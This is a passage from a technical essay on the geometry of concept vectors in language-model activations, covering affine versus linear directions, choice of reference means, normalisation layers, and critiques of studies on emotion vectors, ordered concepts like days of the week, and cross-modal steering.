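The same choice arises when a researcher wants to read a concept from an activation, or remove it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that the word "linear" hides an ambiguity. If a concept is linear in the strict sense, its strength in an activation $v$ depends only on a direction $r$:

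$$\alpha = \frac{r\cdot v}{\|r\|^2}$$

If it is affine, the strength also depends on a reference point $v_0$, an activation that has some standard amount of the concept:

$$\alpha = \frac{r\cdot(v - v_0)}{\|r\|^2}$$

The strict version assumes that the concept is absent at the zero vector. Marshall and colleagues see no justification for this, since activations are often far from zero and the typical amount of a behaviour is rarely zero.

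In an invented model with two coordinates, positive reviews average (12, 3), negative reviews (8, 3) and neutral texts (10, 3), so the direction from negative to positive sentiment is $r$ = (4, 0). A positive review with activation (13, 5) has a strict linear score of 3.25, and the average negative review scores 2, so both look strongly positive. Measured from the neutral average, the scores are 0.75 and −0.5.

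Raw cosines are even more misleading here. The positive review has a cosine of 0.933 with $r$, slightly lower than the average negative review's 0.936.

Now suppose we want to remove the sentiment from this review. Projecting to zero deletes its component along $r$. Projecting to the reference replaces that component with the one in $v_0$:

$$v' = v - \text{proj}_r(v)\qquad\text{or}\qquad v' = v - \text{proj}_r(v) + \text{proj}_r(v_0)$$

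where $\text{proj}_r$ is the part of a vector along $r$. The first gives (0, 5) and the second (10, 5). On the affine scale, the first point has a sentiment of −2.5, which is five times as far from neutral as the average negative review. An operation meant to remove sentiment has produced an activation more negative than almost any real text. The two results differ by $\text{proj}_r(v_0)$, which is (10, 0) for every activation, so they agree only when the reference point is orthogonal to the concept.

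We can estimate how often this matters from Adler and colleagues' figures. Along a random direction, the typical distance between zero and the overall average, divided by the spread of the token averages, equals the length of the overall average divided by the size of the cloud. This ratio is about 1.2 in the middle of GPT-2, 1.5 in Gemma-2's last layer and 3.3 in GPT-2's last layer, where setting a component to zero would move it outside the normal range even for a direction with no special connection to the offset.

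Marshall and colleagues combine the affine projection with steering by using the average activation of inputs without the concept as the reference and adding back a chosen multiple of $r$. In the sentiment example, with negative reviews as the reference, a multiple of 0 moves every review to 8 on the first coordinate, and a multiple of 1 moves them all to 12. Adding $r$ alone would move the positive review from 13 to 17 and an average negative one from 8 to 12, so the result would depend on the starting point. In tests on refusal in ten models, the combined method controlled the behaviour more consistently than adding a vector, and it worked in a model where projecting to zero made the output incoherent.

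Much of the evidence for linear representation supports only the affine version. A linear probe's constant term allows the boundary between the classes to lie anywhere, so a successful probe does not show that the boundary passes through zero.

### Choosing the reference texts

An affine concept needs a reference point, and researchers choose different ones. Xenos and colleagues centre activations on the mean of the class means, so large and small classes count equally. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, uses the average over positive examples for all its affine methods and leaves other choices to future work.

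These choices can change the sign of a measurement. In the sentiment example, a balanced set of reviews averages 10 on the first coordinate. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the average is 11.6. A mildly positive text at 11 scores 0.25 relative to the balanced average and −0.15 relative to the mostly positive one.

They can also change which directions a method finds. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied conceptors, matrices that keep the directions in which a set of activations is large and shrink the rest. In one test, they fitted conceptors to positive reviews only and kept the 20 strongest directions. They then measured how much of the squared length of the positive-minus-negative difference lay in those directions for reviews from a domain left out of the fit, such as a different kind of product.

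| Model | Centered on the positive reviews' own average | Centered on a shared average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21.8% | 48.3% |

Centering positive reviews on their own average removes whatever they have in common, including their positivity. Centering them on the shared average leaves that common part as a displacement from the origin, which the conceptor can pick up. For tweets supporting and opposing various political positions, the choice of average changed the result by less than one point in every model, perhaps because the two sides' averages differ little compared with the variation among tweets.

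There is also more than one way to compute the "general" average. In the measurements above, Adler and colleagues weighted each of the 1,000 tokens equally, but for another calculation in the same paper they averaged over all occurrences, so common tokens counted more. The two averages will differ most along directions related to word frequency, which often have high variance.

Token averages also depend on the corpus. Adler and colleagues compared two collections of web text, Wikipedia, and books published before 1919. Their method predicts how each token's average changes from layer to layer, and predictions based on one corpus were usually less accurate on another, especially between old books and modern text. These results don't show how far the overall average moves, because the researchers centered each set of averages on its own mean before comparing them.

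Centering cannot provide a neutral origin because it places zero at the mean activation of whichever texts the researcher chose, and a different sample of texts gives different angles between activations.

### What zero means to the model

Zero has the advantage that no one has to choose it. It also has a definite role in the model's computation, since a last activation of exactly zero would give all tokens the same score. Unlike the origin of the unembedding vectors, the origin of the last activation is not arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every last activation raises the scores of some tokens more than others and so changes the predictions.

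Zero therefore has a sensible interpretation at the end of the network, though a different one from the reference average. Let $r$ be $\gamma(\text{great}) - \gamma(\text{terrible})$, the difference between two unembedding vectors. Setting the last activation's component along $r$ to zero makes the two words equally likely. If "great" is on average 7.4 times as likely as "terrible", setting the component to its average restores those odds. "Neutral" can reasonably mean either that the two words are equally likely or that their odds are the usual ones.

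In the middle of the network, zero matters because of the normalisation layers, which rescale an activation before the next computation uses it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For each activation $x$ with $D$ coordinates, it subtracts the mean $\bar x$ of that vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s$, then multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant for each coordinate:

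$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \bar x}{s} + \beta_i$$

(Here $\gamma_i$ is a scaling factor, not an unembedding vector.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed that the subtraction is unnecessary. Their version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is the vector's length divided by $\sqrt D$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\|x\|/\sqrt D}$$

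They reported comparable performance with 7% to 64% less running time. Gemma-2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm.

If we leave out the learned factors and constants, LayerNorm turns (1, 2, 6) into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 12, 16), which has the same output. The same shift changes RMSNorm's output from (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) to (0.83, 0.91, 1.21). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's outputs always lie on an ellipsoid centered on zero.

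LayerNorm's subtraction differs from centering because it subtracts the mean of one vector's coordinates, not the mean over many tokens. It would remove the offset of the invented cloud with a mean of 2 in every coordinate, but leave the offset of the cloud with a single coordinate at 100 almost unchanged.

Because of the division, the effect of a steering vector depends on where the activation lies relative to zero. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the effect of a small change $\delta$ on RMSNorm's output, before the learned factors:

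$$\frac{\sqrt D}{\|x\|}\,\big(\delta - \text{proj}_x(\delta)\big)$$

The part of the change parallel to the activation disappears, and the rest is divided by the activation's length, so the same vector has much less effect on a long activation than on a short one.

This may be one reason why uncentered averages steer so poorly. Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0), the offset is (10, 0, 0) and the behaviour is (0, 0, 2). Adding the behaviour alone and dividing by the new length gives a third coordinate of 0.20. Adding the uncentered average, (10, 0, 2), instead gives only 0.10. At ten times the strength, these values rise to 0.89 and 0.18, but with the uncentered average the coordinate can never exceed 0.20, because the offset grows along with the behaviour.

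This does not make zero a good reference for judging whether a concept is present. Normalisation fixes the origin for measuring length, but later computations can ignore a shared offset. For example, if all the keys in an attention head contain the same vector, that vector adds the same amount to each of a token's attention scores and cancels in the softmax. It is reasonable to measure from zero when predicting how adding a vector will affect the model, and from a stated reference when judging whether a text is more positive than usual. The normalisation argument is also weaker for models such as OLMo-2. Adler and colleagues note that OLMo-2 normalises the output of attention instead of its input.

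*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that activations at a given layer have nearly the same length for all inputs, so it treats them as points on a sphere around zero and restores their original length after steering. These nearly constant lengths are little evidence that zero is the right origin, because in many dimensions the distance from almost any point is nearly constant. In the invented cloud with 1,000 coordinates and a mean of 2 in each, the distance from zero varies by about 1%, and the distance from the cloud's own average varies by about 2%.

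## Sets of concept vectors: emotions, traits and days of the week

Researchers who extract many concept vectors at once often subtract the average of the set from each vector, then interpret the angles between the resulting vectors. They might find that joy lies opposite sadness, or that the days of the week form a circle. The subtraction alone produces some of these angles.

### Vectors that must sum to zero

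Take $k$ concept vectors, each the average activation on texts about one concept, and subtract their mean from each to get $u_1, \dots, u_k$. The centered vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i\|u_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}u_i\cdot u_j$$

If all the centered vectors have the same length, dividing by its square turns the first sum into $k$ and the other into a sum of $k(k-1)$ cosines. Therefore

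$$\text{average cosine} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

If $k$ concept vectors have equal lengths after centering, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/($k$ − 1), which is −0.2 for six concepts and −1 for two. If "joy" and "toaster" were the only concepts in a set, centering would make them exact opposites. In the worked example's cloud with equal variances, six unrelated emotions would have cosines near −0.2 after centering, more than six standard deviations below zero. If the lengths differ, the average is no longer exactly −1/($k$ − 1), but the pairwise dot products still add up to a negative number.

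Centering can also make two unrelated groups look like opposite ends of one scale. Suppose a set has three pleasant and three unpleasant emotions, each with a vector of length 1. Before centering, the cosine is 0.5 within each group and 0 between the groups. Centering subtracts 1/3 from every dot product here, including the squared lengths, so the cosine falls to 0.25 within each group and −0.5 between the groups.

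Whitening the centered vectors, or projecting directions out of them, does not remove the constraint that they sum to zero, because both apply the same linear operation to every vector. Subtracting a reference from outside the set, such as neutral text, removes the constraint, but then all the vectors share a component, as the genre vectors did. A fair null therefore has to include the same subtraction.

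### Emotion and persona vectors

Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors from its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026). *From Stories to Features* reports that the Anthropic team (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic stories, measured each emotion relative to the mean of all the other emotions, and then projected out neutral components.

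Leaving an emotion out of its own reference changes nothing about its direction. If $S$ is the sum of all $k$ vectors, then

$$v_i - \frac{S - v_i}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\Big(v_i - \frac{S}{k}\Big)$$

so the vectors only become slightly longer. With 171 emotions the average cosine is about −0.006, which is harmless, but the vectors still depend on which emotions are in the set. *From Stories to Features* makes this objection with the example of calm. Measured against a set of mostly negative emotions, the vector for calm largely reflects the difference between positive and negative feeling, not the contrast between calm and anxious.

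Suppose the two coordinates are pleasantness and excitement, and calm is (1, −1). If the set of emotions averages (−1, 0), the centered vector for calm is (2, −1), which is mostly pleasantness. If the set includes emotions such as enthusiasm and so averages (1, 1), the centered vector is (0, −2), which is purely a lack of excitement.

Chen and colleagues (2025) build persona vectors, which stand for character traits, from prompts that elicit opposite traits. The difference between the two sides does not depend on which other traits are in the study.

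### Twenty-one emotions in twelve small models

Jeong compared emotion vectors across six families of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Jeong gave each model the same short passages about 21 emotions, one of them "neutral", then averaged the final-token activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean of the 21 averages from each average.

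Jeong also measured the average cosine between raw activations on 20 unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday.":

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.830 | 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.854 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.997 | 0.982 |

These values come from one layer per model, chosen because the average cosine among the 21 centered emotion vectors was lowest there. Jeong reasoned that this layer separates the emotions best. But the average cosine of any 21 vectors is at least −0.05, and centered vectors of equal length always reach this minimum, however they are arranged. For example, 20 emotions in two tight clusters of ten, at opposite points, would have the same average cosine as 20 evenly spread emotions, although the emotions within each cluster would be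 hard to tell apart. The rule therefore favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths rather than layers where the emotions are far apart.

To compare two models, Jeong made a 21-by-21 table of cosine distances for each and took the rank correlation between the tables. In the five families other than Gemma, the instruction-tuned models correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92, and base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 or more. Jeong concludes that these five families share nearly the same emotion geometry. The Gemma-3 base model correlated with every other model at only 0.17 to 0.25.

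Shifting and rescaling each model's table can't correct for the differences in raw cosine, because it leaves the order of the entries unchanged and rank correlation depends only on that order. The ordinary correlation doesn't change either. Jeong considered this correction but instead recommends reporting the raw average cosine for each model and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95.

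The mathematical argument is correct, but it covers only adjustments to the finished table. Correcting the vectors before computing their cosines can change the order of those cosines. Suppose joy is (10, 1), fear is (10, −1) and pride is (1, 1). Joy then has a cosine of 0.98 with fear and 0.77 with pride. Dividing each vector's first coordinate by 10 lowers joy's cosine with fear to 0 and leaves its cosine with pride at 0.77. Jeong acknowledges such corrections, including removing leading directions as in *All-but-the-Top*, but did not try any.

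The 0.95 threshold is also a poor test of the emotion vectors, because a high raw cosine mainly reflects a mean offset, which centering has already removed. Gemma's problem is more likely unequal variance. The cosines in its table have a standard deviation of 0.333, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 in the five other families. If the average cosine is near −0.05, Gemma's 21 vectors vary in about 6 effective directions, compared with 15 to 17 in the other models. Rounding may contribute, because Jeong ran the models in a 16-bit format that rounds numbers near 5,000 to the nearest multiple of 4, and the Gemma base model produced invalid values from about layer 12 onwards.

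Much of the structure that the five families share could be the division between unpleasant emotions and the rest. With 11 unpleasant emotions and 10 others, two models would have a rank correlation of 0.75 if pairs on the same side of that division were always closer than pairs on opposite sides and the order was otherwise random. The lowest correlations in the five families are no higher than this. The average of 0.83 suggests some further agreement, but Jeong does not separate it from agreement on which emotions are unpleasant.

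All the models also read the same passages, so their agreement may come partly from passages that resemble each other in topic or wording. Jeong's other experiments make this a serious concern. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the emotional text themselves, the resulting tables correlated with those from the passages at only 0.09 and 0.36. Changing eight settings of that procedure together, such as the prompts and the token position, gave correlations of 0.02 and 0.03 within the same model. Tables from different models given the same passages matched far better than tables from one model under different procedures. Jeong concludes that numbers from different studies are hard to compare, but the result also limits what "shared geometry" can mean, because the agreement depends on the procedure.

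### 1,036 concepts and their opposites

*From Stories to Features* pairs each concept with a named opposite, such as warmth with coldness. Two language models together wrote 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 such pairs. Each story has a counterpart with the same setup and characters but the opposite concept. The researchers averaged activations over each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50, which avoids the massive activations on the first token. They then subtracted one side's average from the other's. They did not subtract an average over the whole set of concepts, so the vectors do not have to sum to zero.

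The vectors are still far from orthogonal. After scaling the Qwen3-8B vectors to length 1, the researchers found that the set has a participation ratio of 10.3. For vectors of length 1, this ratio is one over the average squared cosine, counting each vector's cosine with itself, so

$$\text{typical size of a cosine} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{10.3}} = 0.31$$

A cosine of 0.3 between the vectors for two of these concepts is therefore ordinary, although it is about 20 times the typical magnitude for random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space.

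The averages in the paper look smaller than the typical size of 0.31. Random groups of concepts have a mean cosine of about 0.07, and warmth–coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other concepts. These averages depend on the order in which each pair is named. Renaming "order vs chaos" as "chaos vs order" would reverse the sign of all its cosines, and positive and negative values partly cancel in an average. The typical size does not depend on the naming.

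Related concepts have cosines clearly above this background. Warmth–coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy–indifference and 0.850 with care–harm. A clustering algorithm found fifteen families of concepts, with average cosines within each family of 0.38 to 0.76. High values are expected because the algorithm groups vectors that are already similar, but the same families had similar values in Llama and Gemma models.

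The leading direction accounts for 24% of the total squared length of the Qwen vectors. The researchers interpret it as valence, the difference between good and bad. To check this against outside data, they subtracted average activations on one-star product reviews from those on five-star reviews. The result had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept vector, which is nearly parallel to the leading direction. Random directions would give a far lower cosine, but the concept vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.49 ($\sqrt{0.24}$) with the leading direction. The reviews therefore only partly support the valence interpretation.

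To see whether a few coordinates dominate a concept vector $v$, the researchers computed a participation ratio over its coordinates:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

This measure is 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and 4,096 if all coordinates are equal in size. The median was in the hundreds in the middle layers of all three model families. A random vector with normally distributed coordinates would score about 4,096/3, or 1,365, so the concept vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, but a typical one does not depend on a handful of outlier dimensions. The measure can't detect unequal variance along directions that aren't aligned with the coordinate axes, so the set as a whole can still be concentrated in about ten directions.

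#### Split-half reliability

A cosine between two concept vectors means little if the vectors themselves are noisy. A split-half check divides the texts for one concept into two halves, builds a vector from each and takes the cosine between them. If noise has $c/N$ times the squared length of the true vector when each side has $N$ stories, the expected agreement is

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/N}$$

With 8 stories per side, two independent estimates of the same concept had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. Two concepts with identical true vectors would typically appear to be more than 60 degrees apart. Yet the same vectors separated new stories well. A random story with the concept scored higher than one with its opposite 81% to 93% of the time. Good classification therefore doesn't show that a vector's direction is reliable enough for comparing angles.

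With 128 stories per side, agreement rose to 0.91–0.93, as the formula predicts. With 500 per side, it was 0.994–0.995, higher than the predicted 0.98. The larger test kept matching stories together, so their shared setup cancelled and the noise fell to roughly a quarter.

The researchers compared each concept's distance from its nearest neighbour with the noise in its estimated direction. They measured the distance between vectors from different halves of the sample, so that shared noise could not make two concepts look alike. For every concept in all three models, the distance was more than 2.4 times the noise. Warmth and empathy, for example, are about 19 degrees apart, while two half-sample estimates of the same concept typically differ by 6 degrees.

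High reliability does not rule out a bias that both halves share. When the researchers built a separate vector from each language model's stories, the two versions of a concept had a median cosine of about 0.87 (an angle of about 30 degrees). Changing which model writes the stories therefore typically rotates a vector by more than the angle between warmth and empathy. The angle between those two concepts could still stay about the same if the change moves both vectors the same way, as changes of prompt format largely do.

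The arrangement of concepts was also very similar across models. The cosines of one concept with all the others had a median rank correlation of 0.987 between models. But every model was given the same stories, and for most pairs, word counts alone could tell the two sides apart almost perfectly. To test how much the vectors depend on vocabulary, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs with generic nouns such as "thing". Eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, and the lowest fell to 0.78. The vectors therefore depend on more than distinctive words, but the test does not show how similar the concepts would look in other texts.

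### Days of the week in an invented order

Ordered concepts allow a stricter test, because the researcher can predict the arrangement. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the normal order of the days no longer applied and gave them a scrambled one. They then gave the models prompts such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?". For each day, they averaged the last-token activations over the prompts about that day, then subtracted the mean of these averages from each one.

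Seven days evenly spaced on a circle have cosines of 0.62 with their nearest neighbours, −0.22 with their second-nearest and −0.90 with their third-nearest. These average −0.17, the same as centering produces for seven unrelated vectors of equal length. The average cosine therefore can't distinguish a circle from unrelated vectors, and a strongly negative cosine between two days doesn't mean they have opposite meanings. David and Fomin instead took the rank correlation between the cosine distances and the number of steps separating the days on a circle, which depends only on the order of the values.

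In Gemma-4 31B, the correlation with the invented order was 0.87 for days, 0.81 for months and 0.82 for clock hours. The correlation with the normal order was between −0.05 and 0.05, compared with about 0.6 to 0.8 without the new rule.

Their relabelling control works because a fixed shape can't fit every scrambled order. When they changed the invented order, the arrangement changed to match it. They also scored all 5,040 orderings of the seven days, and the invented order fitted best.

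The control for anisotropy is a null on the same points, which keeps any uneven spread they have. All ten scrambles passed for each of the five concepts (days, months, clock hours, zodiac signs and musical notes) in both Gemma-4 31B and Qwen-3.5 27B. The p-values were below 0.001 for the concepts with twelve items and at most 0.008 for those with seven. If the null reassigns the labels, the smallest possible p-value for seven items is 1/360, or about 0.003. Rotating or reversing a cycle leaves its distances unchanged, so the 5,040 orderings form only 360 different cycles.

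Averaging over questions could create a circle by itself. The questions ask for the item one to six steps ahead. If the activation at the last token mostly encodes the coming answer, the average for a month combines the next six months in the invented order. Neighbouring months share five of the six answers and opposite months share none, so the averages would form a perfect circle even if the vectors for the answers were unrelated. With seven days, any two averages share five answers, so averaging would not create a circle. David and Fomin's other controls address this problem. In Gemma-4 31B, the invented order also appeared when they analysed each step count separately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, and when the prompt only mentioned the item.

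The strongest evidence comes from an intervention rather than from angles. David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with that for another while Gemma-4 31B processed a question asking which day comes next. At the best layers, the model always answered with the day after the substituted one, using an invented order of days when the prompt gave one and the normal order otherwise. A random vector of the same length produced this answer only at the chance rate of 14%.

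The effect depends on the model. Qwen-3.5 9B kept the normal order of the days, and Llama-3.1 8B showed almost no trace of the invented order. The controls support only the claim that some larger models arrange concepts according to the prompt. The angle between the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" therefore depends on the model and its context.

### Text and image vectors

Some models generate both text and images with the same weights. In these models, activations for text tokens lie far from those for image tokens. The same vector could still lead from sad to happy within each group, so the distance alone isn't evidence that the model represents happiness differently in sentences and pictures.

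Suppose a model represents happy and sad texts as (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), and happy and sad images as (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). A happy text has a cosine of 0.98 with a sad text and only 0.01 with a happy image. But happy minus sad is (0, 0, 2) for both texts and images, so the two difference vectors have a cosine of 1.

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested this in three such models. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images edited in opposite directions. They averaged the differences within the pairs, which cancels each medium's offset, and used the vector from one medium to steer the other. They report that text and image activations are clearly separated, but that for many concepts the two difference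 vectors point in similar directions. Steering across media also worked better for concepts whose two vectors were closer together.

A language model judged whether the steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one. In UniAR, the model where transfer worked best, vectors from text were 84% as effective on images as vectors from images, and vectors from images were 74% as effective on text as vectors from text. Emotion transferred well in both directions, but the distinction between left and right mostly did not.

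In the two other models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors appeared to steer images better than image vectors did, with ratios of 1.10 and 1.20. These ratios are hard to interpret because the image vectors may have barely worked. They scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a judge who guessed could produce scores up to 0.5, depending on how often it declared a tie. In UniAR the image vectors scored 0.83, so the transfer there is much harder to attribute to chance.
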